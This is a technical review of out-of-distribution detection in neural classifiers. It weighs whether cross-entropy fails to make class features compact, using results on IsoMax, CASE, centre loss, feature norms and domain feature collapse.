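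Later papers nonetheless repeated this criticism as a general fact. *Minimum Margin Loss for Deep Face Recognition* (2018) describes softmax loss as suitable for closed-set tasks, where every test class appears in training, but not for most face recognition. *Center Loss Regularization for Continual Learning* (2021) states that softmax features "often exhibit high intra-class variance" and are not discriminative enough for open-set problems.

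Open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, had already produced methods that penalise spread. Masana and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Bodesheim and colleagues that projects all training images of a class onto a single point and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest such point. It learned only the projection, using handcrafted features, but later methods used neural networks to learn the features as well. Hassen and Chan (2020) trained a network to bring examples close to their class mean, estimated from each training batch, while Miller and colleagues (2021) fixed the class centres in advance.

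### Training without softmax

Masana and colleagues brought this approach to OOD detection with deep networks. They hypothesize that overconfidence is "inherent to the used cross-entropy" and test this by training without softmax.

They used the contrastive loss, an older method that works on pairs of images. If D is the distance between the feature vectors of two images, the pair contributes

½ D² if both images have the same label

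½ max(0, M − D)² if they have different labels

where M is a chosen margin. With M = 10, two images of the same class at a distance of 3 contribute 4.5. Two images of different classes contribute 8 at a distance of 6 and nothing at a distance of 12. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss penalises spread in every direction. The distance to the learned clusters then serves as the OOD score. In a variant called out-of-distribution mining, the training pairs also include an ID image with an OOD image, which count as having different labels. The variant never pairs two OOD images, because that could force them into a cluster of their own.

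The main experiment used photographs of Chinese traffic signs. Half of the sign classes served as ID data and some of the rest as unseen OOD classes, alongside patches of background and Gaussian noise. Both methods used the same type of network, and the cross-entropy network used ODIN as its detector. Masana and colleagues kept very similar signs, such as all the speed limits, on the same side of the ID-OOD split. In the supplement they also report averages over ten random splits. These are the FPR95 values, in per cent, without any OOD images in training:

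| OOD images | Chosen split: ODIN / contrastive | Random splits: ODIN / contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen traffic signs | 8.7 / 5.2 | 20.9 / 21.1 |
| Background patches | 22.4 / 0.3 | 8.4 / 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.03 / 0.3 |

On the random splits, the contrastive loss's advantage on unseen signs disappears in FPR95 and is only 0.7 points in AUROC, less than the standard deviation across splits. These splits can put a left-turn sign in the ID set and the matching right-turn sign in the OOD set. The contrastive loss helps with background patches on both kinds of split, so it seems to help mostly with far-OOD detection.

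Results on smaller datasets were also mixed. With the digits 2, 6 and 7 as the known classes, the contrastive loss raised AUROC on unseen digits from 92.3% to 94.5%. On house numbers, CIFAR-10 images and noise, it improved FPR95 but slightly reduced AUROC. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the contrastive loss and OOD mining classified only 54% of the test images correctly, against 80% for cross-entropy. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 66%, well above ODIN's 40%, but ODIN's score was worse than chance and therefore easy to beat.

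For the digit experiment, Masana and colleagues plotted the softmax outputs of the cross-entropy network next to the learned features of the contrastive network, so the two plots show different quantities. The contrastive features are visibly compact, but the spread of the cross-entropy features was not measured. The claim that cross-entropy features are less compact therefore rests on the detection results and the design of the losses.

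The same plots are also evidence against the claim that dividing inputs among the known classes causes overconfidence. The cross-entropy network had low confidence on house numbers, even though its outputs still had to sum to one. Softmax can assign an unfamiliar image equal probabilities, such as 10% for each of ten classes. The sum-to-one constraint explains why the network cannot output "none of these", but unequal probabilities must come from the logits, and therefore from the position of the feature vector.

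### IsoMax: logits from distances

Macêdo and colleagues kept softmax and cross-entropy but replaced the linear layer. In their IsoMax loss, the logit of a class is −E·D_c, where D_c is the plain distance from the feature vector to a learned prototype of the class and E is a constant called the "entropic scale". They object to softmax loss mainly because its logits are dot products, which favour certain directions in feature space over others. They expect that using distances instead will tend to concentrate features around the prototypes.

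They also object that minimising cross-entropy drives the entropy of the predictions towards zero, which makes the network overconfident. To remedy this, they train with an entropic scale of E = 10 and remove it at test time. For a feature vector at a distance of 1 from its own prototype and 2 from each of nine others, the confidence in training is 0.9996, so the loss is already tiny. Without the scale, the confidence is 0.23 and the entropy is 97% of the maximum. Removing the scale does not change the predicted class, because the order of the distances stays the same.

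Using entropy as the score for both losses, they obtained these AUROCs, in per cent:

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Softmax loss | IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.8 | 96.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.7 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 76.3 | 92.0 |

Detection improved while classification accuracy stayed about the same. But the TinyImageNet and LSUN images were resized versions, which OpenOOD later excluded as too easy to detect. The gain also depends on the metric. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, AUROC rose from 81.8% to 88.8%, but the share of OOD images caught at the usual 95% threshold fell from 24.8% to 23.6%.

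An ablation with DenseNets trained on SVHN separated the effects of the distance-based head and the entropic scale, E. With E = 1, IsoMax already detected OOD inputs better than softmax loss, though its predictions had only slightly higher entropy. Raising E to 3 and then to 10 improved detection further, but larger values did not help more. Training with E = 1 and changing the temperature afterwards did worse than training with E = 10, so the scale affects the features the network learns, not only the final probabilities.

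Macêdo and colleagues did not measure within-class variance in this work. Part of their case for concentration relies indirectly on the strong published results of the Mahalanobis detector, which they take as a sign that treating classes as clusters around a centre helps. But that detector did worse than MSP in the later OpenOOD tests.

The IsoMax formula only weakly supports the rest of their case, that the loss can fall only if features approach their own prototypes while the prototypes stay far apart. With ten prototypes in a simplex ETF at distance 1 from the origin, and E = 10, a feature vector exactly on its prototype has a loss of about 0.000003. If the vector moves outwards along the line from the origin through the prototype, the loss rises but stays below 0.00014 however far it goes. Like ordinary softmax loss, IsoMax barely penalizes well-classified examples for spreading out.

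### Normalised distances and IsoMax+

A follow-up by two of the IsoMax researchers tested where the features actually lie. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, used the distance to the nearest prototype as an OOD score. If IsoMax had gathered the known classes around their prototypes and left OOD inputs further away, this score should work well. They also introduced IsoMax+, which scales features and prototypes to length one before computing distances and multiplies the distances by a learned constant. The AUROCs below, in per cent, are averages over SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN:

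| Network and ID data | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 65.5 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.8 | 50.1 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 95.2 | 97.3 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 |

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the distance score on IsoMax features is no better than chance, although entropy on the same features reaches 90.8%. Macêdo and Ludermir conclude that IsoMax does not bring ID inputs closer to the prototypes than OOD inputs. So the original improvement in detection can't have come from concentration around the prototypes. The experiment does not rule out that the features of a class are compact around their own mean, at some distance from the prototype.

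Plots of the distances confirm that IsoMax+ brought ID inputs closer to the prototypes than OOD inputs. Scaling the feature vectors and prototypes to length one penalises spread in the features more strongly. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the distance from a feature vector to a prototype depends only on the angle between them. A component orthogonal to every prototype turns the feature vector away from all of them. In an unnormalised linear head that component has no effect on the loss, but here it makes the logits more alike and raises the loss.

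However, normalisation also discards the feature norm, which strongly affects ordinary softmax confidence. Macêdo and Ludermir measured distances to the prototypes, which are more direct evidence of compactness than a detection score. But they compared only IsoMax and IsoMax+, so it remained unknown how compact the features of the softmax-trained networks were.

### CASE: separate terms for compactness and separation

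Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, make the argument about compactness most explicitly. They hold that cross-entropy can't guarantee compact or well-separated classes, and train with one loss term for each property. The separability term pushes the learned class centres apart. The compactness term is

L_comp = −log [exp(−e_y / s) / Σ_j exp(−e_j / s)]

where e_j is the squared distance between the feature vector and the centre of class j, both scaled to length one. The network computes the number s, between 0 and 1, separately for each image.

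Substituting e_j = 2 − 2 cos θ_j into the formula gives logits of (2/s) cos θ_j plus a constant that softmax cancels. The compactness term is therefore cross-entropy with a linear head, using unit-length weights and features and a temperature that varies from image to image. It encourages features to turn towards their class centre, for the same reason as in IsoMax+, but a small s can also make the loss tiny for a feature vector that is only closer to the right centre than to the others.

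Feng and colleagues compared CASE with cross-entropy on nine OOD datasets, using ODIN as the detector for both. CASE raised average AUROC from 88.4% to 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.1% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the compactness term alone reached 87.7%, so adding the separability term raised AUROC by only about one point. On CIFAR-10, another replacement loss, Generalized ODIN, did slightly better than CASE, with 96.8%.

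In its main experiments, the CASE paper infers compactness from these results. It plots ODIN scores for ID and OOD images but does not measure how far the features lie from their class means. CASE also reduced the error rate on CIFAR-100, from 30.5% with cross-entropy to 25.4%. In the IsoMax experiments, a ResNet-34 trained with ordinary softmax loss had an error rate of only 22.7% on the same dataset. The CASE paper's cross-entropy baseline was therefore fairly weak, and some of the improvement in OOD detection may come from better classification in general.

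### Did compactness cause the improvement?

A better detection score under a new loss doesn't show that compactness caused the improvement, because each of these losses changes several things at once. IsoMax changes the form of the logits and the temperature, and IsoMax+ and CASE also remove the influence of the feature norm. Masana and colleagues changed both the loss and the detector, comparing a distance score with ODIN. Any of these changes could affect OOD detection even if the classes stayed as spread out as before.

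The choice of detector can reverse a comparison between two losses, so a single AUROC is a poor measure of any property of the features. Feng and colleagues also tested CESED, an earlier loss with evenly spaced, fixed class centres that was also meant to improve the features. On CIFAR-100 with ODIN, CESED had an average AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 78.1% for cross-entropy. With the energy score on the same networks, CESED had 73.0% and cross-entropy 77.3%.

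Adding centre loss to an ordinary classifier comes closer to isolating compactness, because the linear head stays the same and only the penalty on spread is new. Macêdo and colleagues ran this comparison alongside IsoMax, with entropy as the score in every case. The table gives average AUROC in per cent:

| Network and ID data | Softmax loss | With centre loss | IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 97.3 |
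| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 98.2 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

Centre loss, which penalises spread directly, changed AUROC by between −0.7 and +2.1 points, even though Macêdo and colleagues chose its weight λ using OOD data. It reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 7 to 8 points, but IsoMax improved both metrics far more. If compactness were the main reason for the gains from new losses, we would expect centre loss to do better.

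The test is not decisive, though. Macêdo and colleagues tried only two values of λ, 0.01 and 0.003, and did not report whether either made the classes more compact. They also used entropy as the score. Tighter classes improve detection by entropy only when OOD features fall between the clusters, so a density score might have shown a larger effect. The baselines are also unstable. For a ResNet-34 trained on SVHN with ordinary softmax loss, the average AUROC is 94.7% in this table but 88.2% in the paper's main results, with the same network, data and score. That difference is three times the largest effect of centre loss.

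## The case that cross-entropy already gives a usable geometry

MSP separates OOD from ID images better than chance, so softmax confidence carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues collected published results and found AUROCs from about 75% to 99%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs typically added only 1 to 5 points, although one of them, DUQ, raised AUROC from 84.3% to 95.5% with Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data. MSP's average AUROCs in the later OpenOOD tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K fall in the same range.

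Pearce and colleagues explain this success by two "implicit biases", tendencies that ordinary training produces without anyone building them in. One concerns how the final layer is arranged, and the other concerns what the earlier layers do to an unfamiliar image. Their explanation covers only the ranking of inputs, not calibration, so a network can fit it and still be far too confident on noise.

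### Tight clusters at the minimum of the loss

The first part is a theorem about the minimum of cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vectors. At this minimum, each class's features form a tight cluster, the class's weight vector points at the centre of that cluster, the biases are zero, and the weight vectors have equal length and form a simplex ETF. Neural collapse leads to the same arrangement.

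The theorem assumes equally frequent classes, Gaussian clusters whose means all lie at one fixed distance from the origin, and at least K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes. It places no other limit on where the clusters are, as if the earlier layers could map any image to any point.

Tight clusters have lower loss because cross-entropy is convex in the feature vector, so spreading a class around its mean can only raise the average loss. With two classes, the loss is 0.0067 if every example has a margin of 5, but the average loss is 0.0247 if half have a margin of 3 and half have a margin of 7. The even spacing follows from pushing every wrong logit as low as possible at once, and a bias only adds to the penalty.

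This is compatible with the complaint that cross-entropy does not require compact classes, though the two seem to conflict. Compact classes give the lowest loss, but the gradient towards them nearly vanishes once the classifier is confident.

The theorem is also stronger than its proof supports. In the proof, the covariance Σ of a class affects the loss only through products of the form w·Σw, where w is a weight vector. Spread in directions perpendicular to every weight vector, which the final layer discards, does not affect the loss, so a class need not be compact in those directions at the minimum. This matters for density scores but not for MSP.

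Pearce and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this arrangement, using small networks with two and five classes, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet. The biases and the lengths of the weight vectors fitted the theorem, and the cosines between the vectors clustered around −1/(K−1). With many classes the cosines were skewed upwards, because related classes such as dog breeds share features. In the ResNet-18s, the feature vectors of most training images pointed almost exactly along a weight vector, but in the networks they plotted, the feature clusters had not shrunk to points.

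The agreement on angles is stronger evidence in networks with few classes, because with many classes random directions would come close to the ideal too. For a hundred classes, the ideal cosine is −0.01, and random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.05 of zero.

### Freezing the final layer

Even spacing between classes helps detection because MSP flags inputs that score lower than nearly all the training data. Inputs from a class squeezed between two others can never score very high, and a threshold low enough to accept them also accepts many out-of-distribution inputs.

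Suppose three classes in a plane have weight vectors of length one, all features have norm 3, and the training features of each class lie within 10° of its weight vector. If the weight vectors are 120° apart, the lowest confidence on any training feature is 0.974, and a threshold at that level accepts 17% of all directions. If the weight vectors are instead at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so that one class sits between the other two, the lowest training confidence drops to 0.894, and a threshold there accepts 51% of all directions. Pearce and colleagues prove more generally that evenly spaced weight vectors make the region that the threshold rejects as large as possible. Their proof uses a straight-edged approximation of that region and assumes that confidence always falls as a feature vector turns away from its nearest weight vector.

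To test the effect in a network, they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 16 features. They fixed its final weights in various arrangements, including one like the squeezed case above, and trained the other layers on three classes of MNIST digits. Fashion MNIST served as OOD data. All the arrangements reached a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but their AUROCs differed greatly. Only the evenly spaced weights and an ordinary trainable final layer detected OOD data well. The uneven arrangements also ended with a higher cross-entropy, as the theorem predicts.

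This experiment is the best evidence that minimising cross-entropy moves the final layer towards an arrangement useful for detection, since the trainable layer reached a good one without OOD data. It also shows that arrangements with the same test accuracy can differ in how useful they are for detection. But the experiment varied the spacing of the weight vectors, not the tightness of the clusters, and it used one easy task, two epochs of training and three runs per arrangement.

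### Deep layers as filters

A good final layer is not enough for a network to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane and a LeNet on three classes of digits. Both learned well-spaced class boundaries. The LeNet mapped pictures of clothing to the low-confidence region around the boundaries, but the small network gave high confidence to points far outside its training data.

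They attribute the difference to filtering. A convolutional filter multiplies a patch of activations by a pattern of weights and adds up the products, so its output is largest when the patch matches the pattern. Training shapes the later filters to pick out whatever distinguishes the known classes. An unfamiliar image will rarely contain those patterns, and when it does contain some, they will rarely form a combination typical of one class. Its feature vector should therefore be shorter than usual and point in an unusual direction. Points in a plane contain no patterns to extract, so they are not filtered in this way.

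Moderate changes in a feature vector's norm and direction lower the confidence more together than either does alone. In the earlier example with three classes 120° apart, halving a norm of 6 left the confidence above 0.97, as did turning the vector by 40°, but doing both lowered it to 0.851.

Pearce and colleagues plotted norms and largest cosines for ResNet-18s trained on five datasets, each tested against the other four. Both tended to be lower for OOD images, though the distributions overlapped. Deeper networks seem to separate the two better. They trained networks with different numbers of convolutional layers on MNIST or Fashion MNIST and used the other dataset as OOD data. Accuracy soon stopped improving with depth, while AUROC kept rising. They suggest this is because deeper filters cover larger parts of an image, and an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain a whole sleeve than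 a short edge.

Their most literal test used MNIST digits shrunk to 9×9 pixels, each black or white. They drew 2^27 (about 134 million) of the 2^81 possible images at random and looked at the five that a trained convolutional network classified most confidently in each class. These images were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits.

That result is visually striking but fairly weak evidence. A linear classifier, which has no deep layers, also gives its highest scores to inputs that resemble its weights. Random pixels almost never form a letter or a shoe, so the test also provides little evidence about structured images from unknown classes, which a detector has to catch.

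Pearce and colleagues prove that a shorter feature vector lowers softmax confidence, whatever the arrangement of the weights, and that the even arrangement minimises the loss under their assumptions. OOD images have been observed to produce shorter and misaligned feature vectors, but the theory does not require this, and the explanation fails for any image that does not behave this way.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

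In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide independent evidence for the observed step. They found that predictions move towards one constant output as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For cross-entropy, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

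They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a weak classifier to tell it from the training data. They then measured each prediction's distance from the constant and averaged the distances. Averaging the predictions first could have made confident errors spread over many classes look like cautious predictions. The average distance shrank as the test sets became more unusual.

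In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues traced the cause to a mismatch between features and weights. Each layer's weight matrix amplifies mainly a few directions, and the features of training images lie largely within them. As the researchers rotated images or added noise, more of each feature vector fell outside those directions, and the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. Their theoretical analysis supports this mechanism, but only for simplified ReLU networks with two classes.

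The same drift appeared with squared error and with a loss for regression, so it is not a special merit of cross-entropy, but it is evidence against the idea that cross-entropy makes networks less cautious than other losses would. It is also compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns inputs magnified without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues worked with corrupted and unfamiliar images. But the cautious output can still look confident. If 90% of the training images belong to one class, a network whose output no longer depends on the input will predict that class with about 90% confidence.

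### Detecting what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, reached a similar view from work on open-set recognition. They argue that logit-based detectors mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Their main example is a detector that uses the largest logit as its score. A photograph of an unknown animal may contain many new details, but if it activates few of the learned features, every logit stays low.

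A DenseNet was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four held out. Images of known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of held-out classes had about six. The feature vectors of held-out images thus had smaller norms because fewer features were strongly active.

Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to test whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with outlined objects, supplemented with ImageNet images. They then blurred only the object in each test photograph, so any feature whose activation dropped must depend on the object. For the novel image with the lowest top logit, they added up how much each type of feature had reduced that logit compared with an average image of the predicted class. Features that normally fire on the object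 and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of a total reduction of about 7.5. Across all 857 novel images, features of this type explained nearly all the variation in the score. The same features were more active than average in the novel images that the detector scored as least novel and therefore missed.

They also derived three predictions:

- **The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance.** It did on all five tests, with AUROCs of 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% against 51.5% on the harder ImageNet split.
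- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** Blurring the objects in images of known classes reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Training on additional classes should help.** With ten CIFAR-100 classes known and ten novel, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten known logits.

The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is the least convincing of the three, since another distance rule, nearest neighbour, beat MSP on CIFAR-10 in the OpenOOD tests. The additional classes are more informative for the dispute over cross-entropy, because both runs used the same loss and AUROC rose by 13 points when only the labelled data changed.

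### Does a short feature vector mean an unfamiliar image?

Several other groups had found shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern by showing that the norm of a hidden layer acts as the confidence of a classifier concealed in that layer. *T2FNorm* (2023) gives a simpler explanation, closer to Dietterich and Guyer's. An active ReLU unit indicates a feature of the training data, so an image with fewer of those features has a smaller norm. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that OOD features gather near a single point and uses the distance from that point as a score.

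The last hidden layer is not always the best place to measure the norm. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that cross-entropy training forces the final feature vector to be long, and that unseen images can also activate a network's filters. It therefore creates artificial OOD images from the training images and picks the block of layers where the norms of the artificial and original images differ most.

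Work on large pretrained networks has since weakened the general claim that unknown images have shorter feature vectors. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that PostMax, a leading open-set method, divides the top logit by the feature norm because unknown images had *longer* feature vectors in the networks its developers studied. Other groups had found shorter ones, and in some published plots the norms of unknown images lie above those of some known classes and below those of others. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also concludes that modern models can violate the basic assumption of norm-based detectors. In its experiments, halving the norm of OOD features made the Mahalanobis detector accept all of them as ID.

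Rabinowitz and colleagues also challenge the idea that networks only detect what is missing. The final layer computes a class's logit by multiplying each feature by the class's weight for it and adding up the results. Many of those weights are close to zero, which stops features of other classes from interfering. According to their "attenuation hypothesis", the small weights also suppress evidence that an image is unfamiliar, because unknown images often activate the features with small weights in unexpected ways.

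For example, the transformer Hiera-H gave 40 images of one ImageNet class an average top logit of 8.96. For the unknown images that it most confidently put in that class, the average was 8.14. The COSTARR score separated the two groups more clearly, at 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. COSTARR compares an image's raw and weighted features with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled top logit. Across five pretrained architectures with ImageNet-1K as the known data, Rabinowitz and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods, and removing either kind of feature made the score worse.

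Dietterich and Guyer's account therefore describes logits better than it describes features. This mildly supports the argument about cross-entropy, since COSTARR found additional evidence of novelty in existing classifiers without retraining them. However, feature norm alone is no longer a reliable sign of familiarity.

### Conditions outside the tests

Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to unrelated OOD datasets, chosen without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, and to training data with little ambiguity between classes. Ambiguity matters because a classifier should also be unsure about an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar. With ordinary MNIST as ID data and Fashion MNIST as OOD data, they obtained an AUROC of around 94% from softmax confidence. They cite an AUROC of 84% for "Dirty-MNIST", a version with many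 deliberately ambiguous digits, where a density-based method reached 99.8%.

Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones are harder to explain with any account based on missing features, because few features are missing. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap," in which a network confuses such classes with familiar ones at high confidence. In their own analysis of failures, Pearce and colleagues also attribute more of the lost AUROC to feature overlap than to extrapolation.

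Dietterich and Guyer expect two further failures. A photograph that shows a known object beside a novel one activates all the familiar features, so the novel object goes unnoticed. An attacker can also alter the pixels of an unfamiliar image to raise one logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines this threat for scores such as MSP. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on adversarial images do not drift towards the cautious constant. Pearce and colleagues did not study such images.

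## The case that class labels, not the loss, are the limit

A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. If part of an aeroplane activates features that count towards "cat", the network will confidently classify it as a cat. Li and colleagues object to classifier-based detectors because training on class labels only requires a classifier to tell its own classes apart, so it need not represent the features that distinguish a new class.

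On this view, replacing cross-entropy with another label-based loss does not fix the problem. Suppose two networks trained on cats and dogs treat every cat and dog image identically, but one gives horses the same feature vectors as dogs while the other maps them to an empty part of feature space. Both networks have the same training loss under cross-entropy, and also under centre loss, the contrastive loss and IsoMax, because all of these losses use only the images of cats and dogs. Making the classes compact does not help detect horses if their features fall inside the dog cluster.

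The same example limits the argument, because no loss rules out the second network either. Which network training produces depends on the architecture, regularisation, initial weights and any earlier training. Labels therefore don't guarantee features that reveal new classes, but a trained network may have them anyway.

### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. According to Li and colleagues, logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give. That description fits MSP and entropy better than energy. Neither type of detector measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

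An ID image can have an uncertain label, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, the AUROC was only around 60%.

A classifier can also label an OOD image confidently. The logit-based scores did about as well as chance on pictures of striped surfaces from the Textures dataset. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

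Li and colleagues found the same in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, got 96.3% right. At the usual threshold, MSP accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This example is weaker than it looks because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels. Accepting its pairs does no harm if the model answers them correctly, and Li and colleagues themselves argue that handling such mild shifts is often better than flagging them.

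Distance scores can also struggle even when ID and OOD features differ, because the differences may lie in only a few directions and ID data alone can't show which ones. In one transformer, using the directions that best distinguished ImageNet-OOD from ID data made the Mahalanobis detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training set and asks the network to be uncertain about them. For a labelled image x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

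L = −log p_y(x) − (α/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

The second term is lowest when all K classes get equal probability. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with α = 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST, whose digits don't look much like the outliers. The network also became less accurate on ID images, and its accuracy on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

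Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on one model. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as ID data accumulate, although those data provide no information about unknown classes. They tested a Bayesian final layer on fixed ResNet-18 features, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As training data increased, the Bayesian layer's detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary final layer.

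That experiment is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, whose members can also differ in their features. The two networks in the horse example fit cat and dog photographs equally well, so an ensemble containing both could keep disagreeing about horses however much ID data it had.

Adding an "unseen" class changes the question the classifier is trained to answer, and Li and colleagues call it the most natural way to resolve the mismatch. But the extra class needs training examples that resemble the OOD inputs the model will later receive. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The model classified bottles and cans as unseen but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

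Larger models learn more varied features, but the variety increases slowly with model size. The largest of twelve models compared was a DINOv2 vision transformer, trained without labels on a very large image collection. Li and colleagues estimated that any detector using its features would still have over 5% error on ImageNet-OOD. Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together improved detection of Textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

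A density model of the ID data needs no labels, but it too can mislead. Suppose ID and OOD values are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A normal model with the correct ID mean of 0 ranks points by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model with a mean far below 0 fits the ID data badly, but it ranks points from lowest to highest value and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Detection depends on how likely a point is under the OOD distribution relative to the ID one, and the ID density gives only the denominator of that ratio.

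### When all training images share a domain

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) give the argument an information-theoretic form. They consider classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. Knowing that an image is a tissue slide does not help to tell one kind of tissue from another, so the labels give no reason to keep that information, even though it should make a handwritten digit easy to tell from a tissue slide.

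Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It makes four assumptions:

- An image x consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y that are independent of each other.
- All training images belong to one domain, and x_y alone determines their labels.
- The feature vector z is a fixed function of the image and keeps everything the image reveals about its label y.
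- Training minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y), which penalises information in z and rewards information about the label.

The result is I(x_d; z) = 0, so z contains no information about the domain features. The proof compares representations that keep all the label information. The second term of the objective is the same for all of them, so the best one contains the least information overall. For example, with two equally common classes, the label takes one bit. If z also records an independent yes-or-no domain feature, it takes two bits, and the objective is one bit worse.

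The argument depends mainly on the last assumption. Cross-entropy has no term that penalises extra information in z, so any compression has to come from weight decay or from the way training proceeds. Yang and colleagues accept that real training may not compress fully. The theorem also restricts z only on the distribution for which the objective is computed. A network trained on tissue slides could ignore every difference in stain or lighting among them and still give a digit a very unusual feature vector, since training included no digits.

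Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover partial compression. It limits how accurately a variable can be guessed from limited information. If z holds 0.1 bits about which of two equally likely domains an image belongs to, any guess based on z is wrong at least 32% of the time. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. Good detection therefore proves that z contains domain information, but poor detection doesn't prove that z lacks it, because the score may use z badly. They acknowledge this and did not measure I(x_d; z) directly.

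Their experiments used eleven datasets, including butterflies, food, satellite images and kidney tissue. In each, they held out a third of the classes, chosen at random five times, and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the remaining classes with cross-entropy. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent, excluding the Rock dataset, which they treated as an outlier. FPR95 here follows the OpenOOD convention of treating OOD images as the positive class.

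| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbour with domain filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Nearest neighbour on frozen DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |

The failures are sometimes severe. For a network trained on colon tissue, MSP had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight other datasets. This included 38.2% on MNIST digits and 96.1% on Textures, but only 3.3% on chest X-rays. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% as the figure for MNIST alone.)

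However, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 94.4% on other domains with the same cross-entropy networks. By the paper's own reasoning, this means the networks' features retained a good deal of domain information, though some of it may be left over from ImageNet pretraining. Much of MSP's failure therefore comes from the score itself, which doesn't use all the information in the features.

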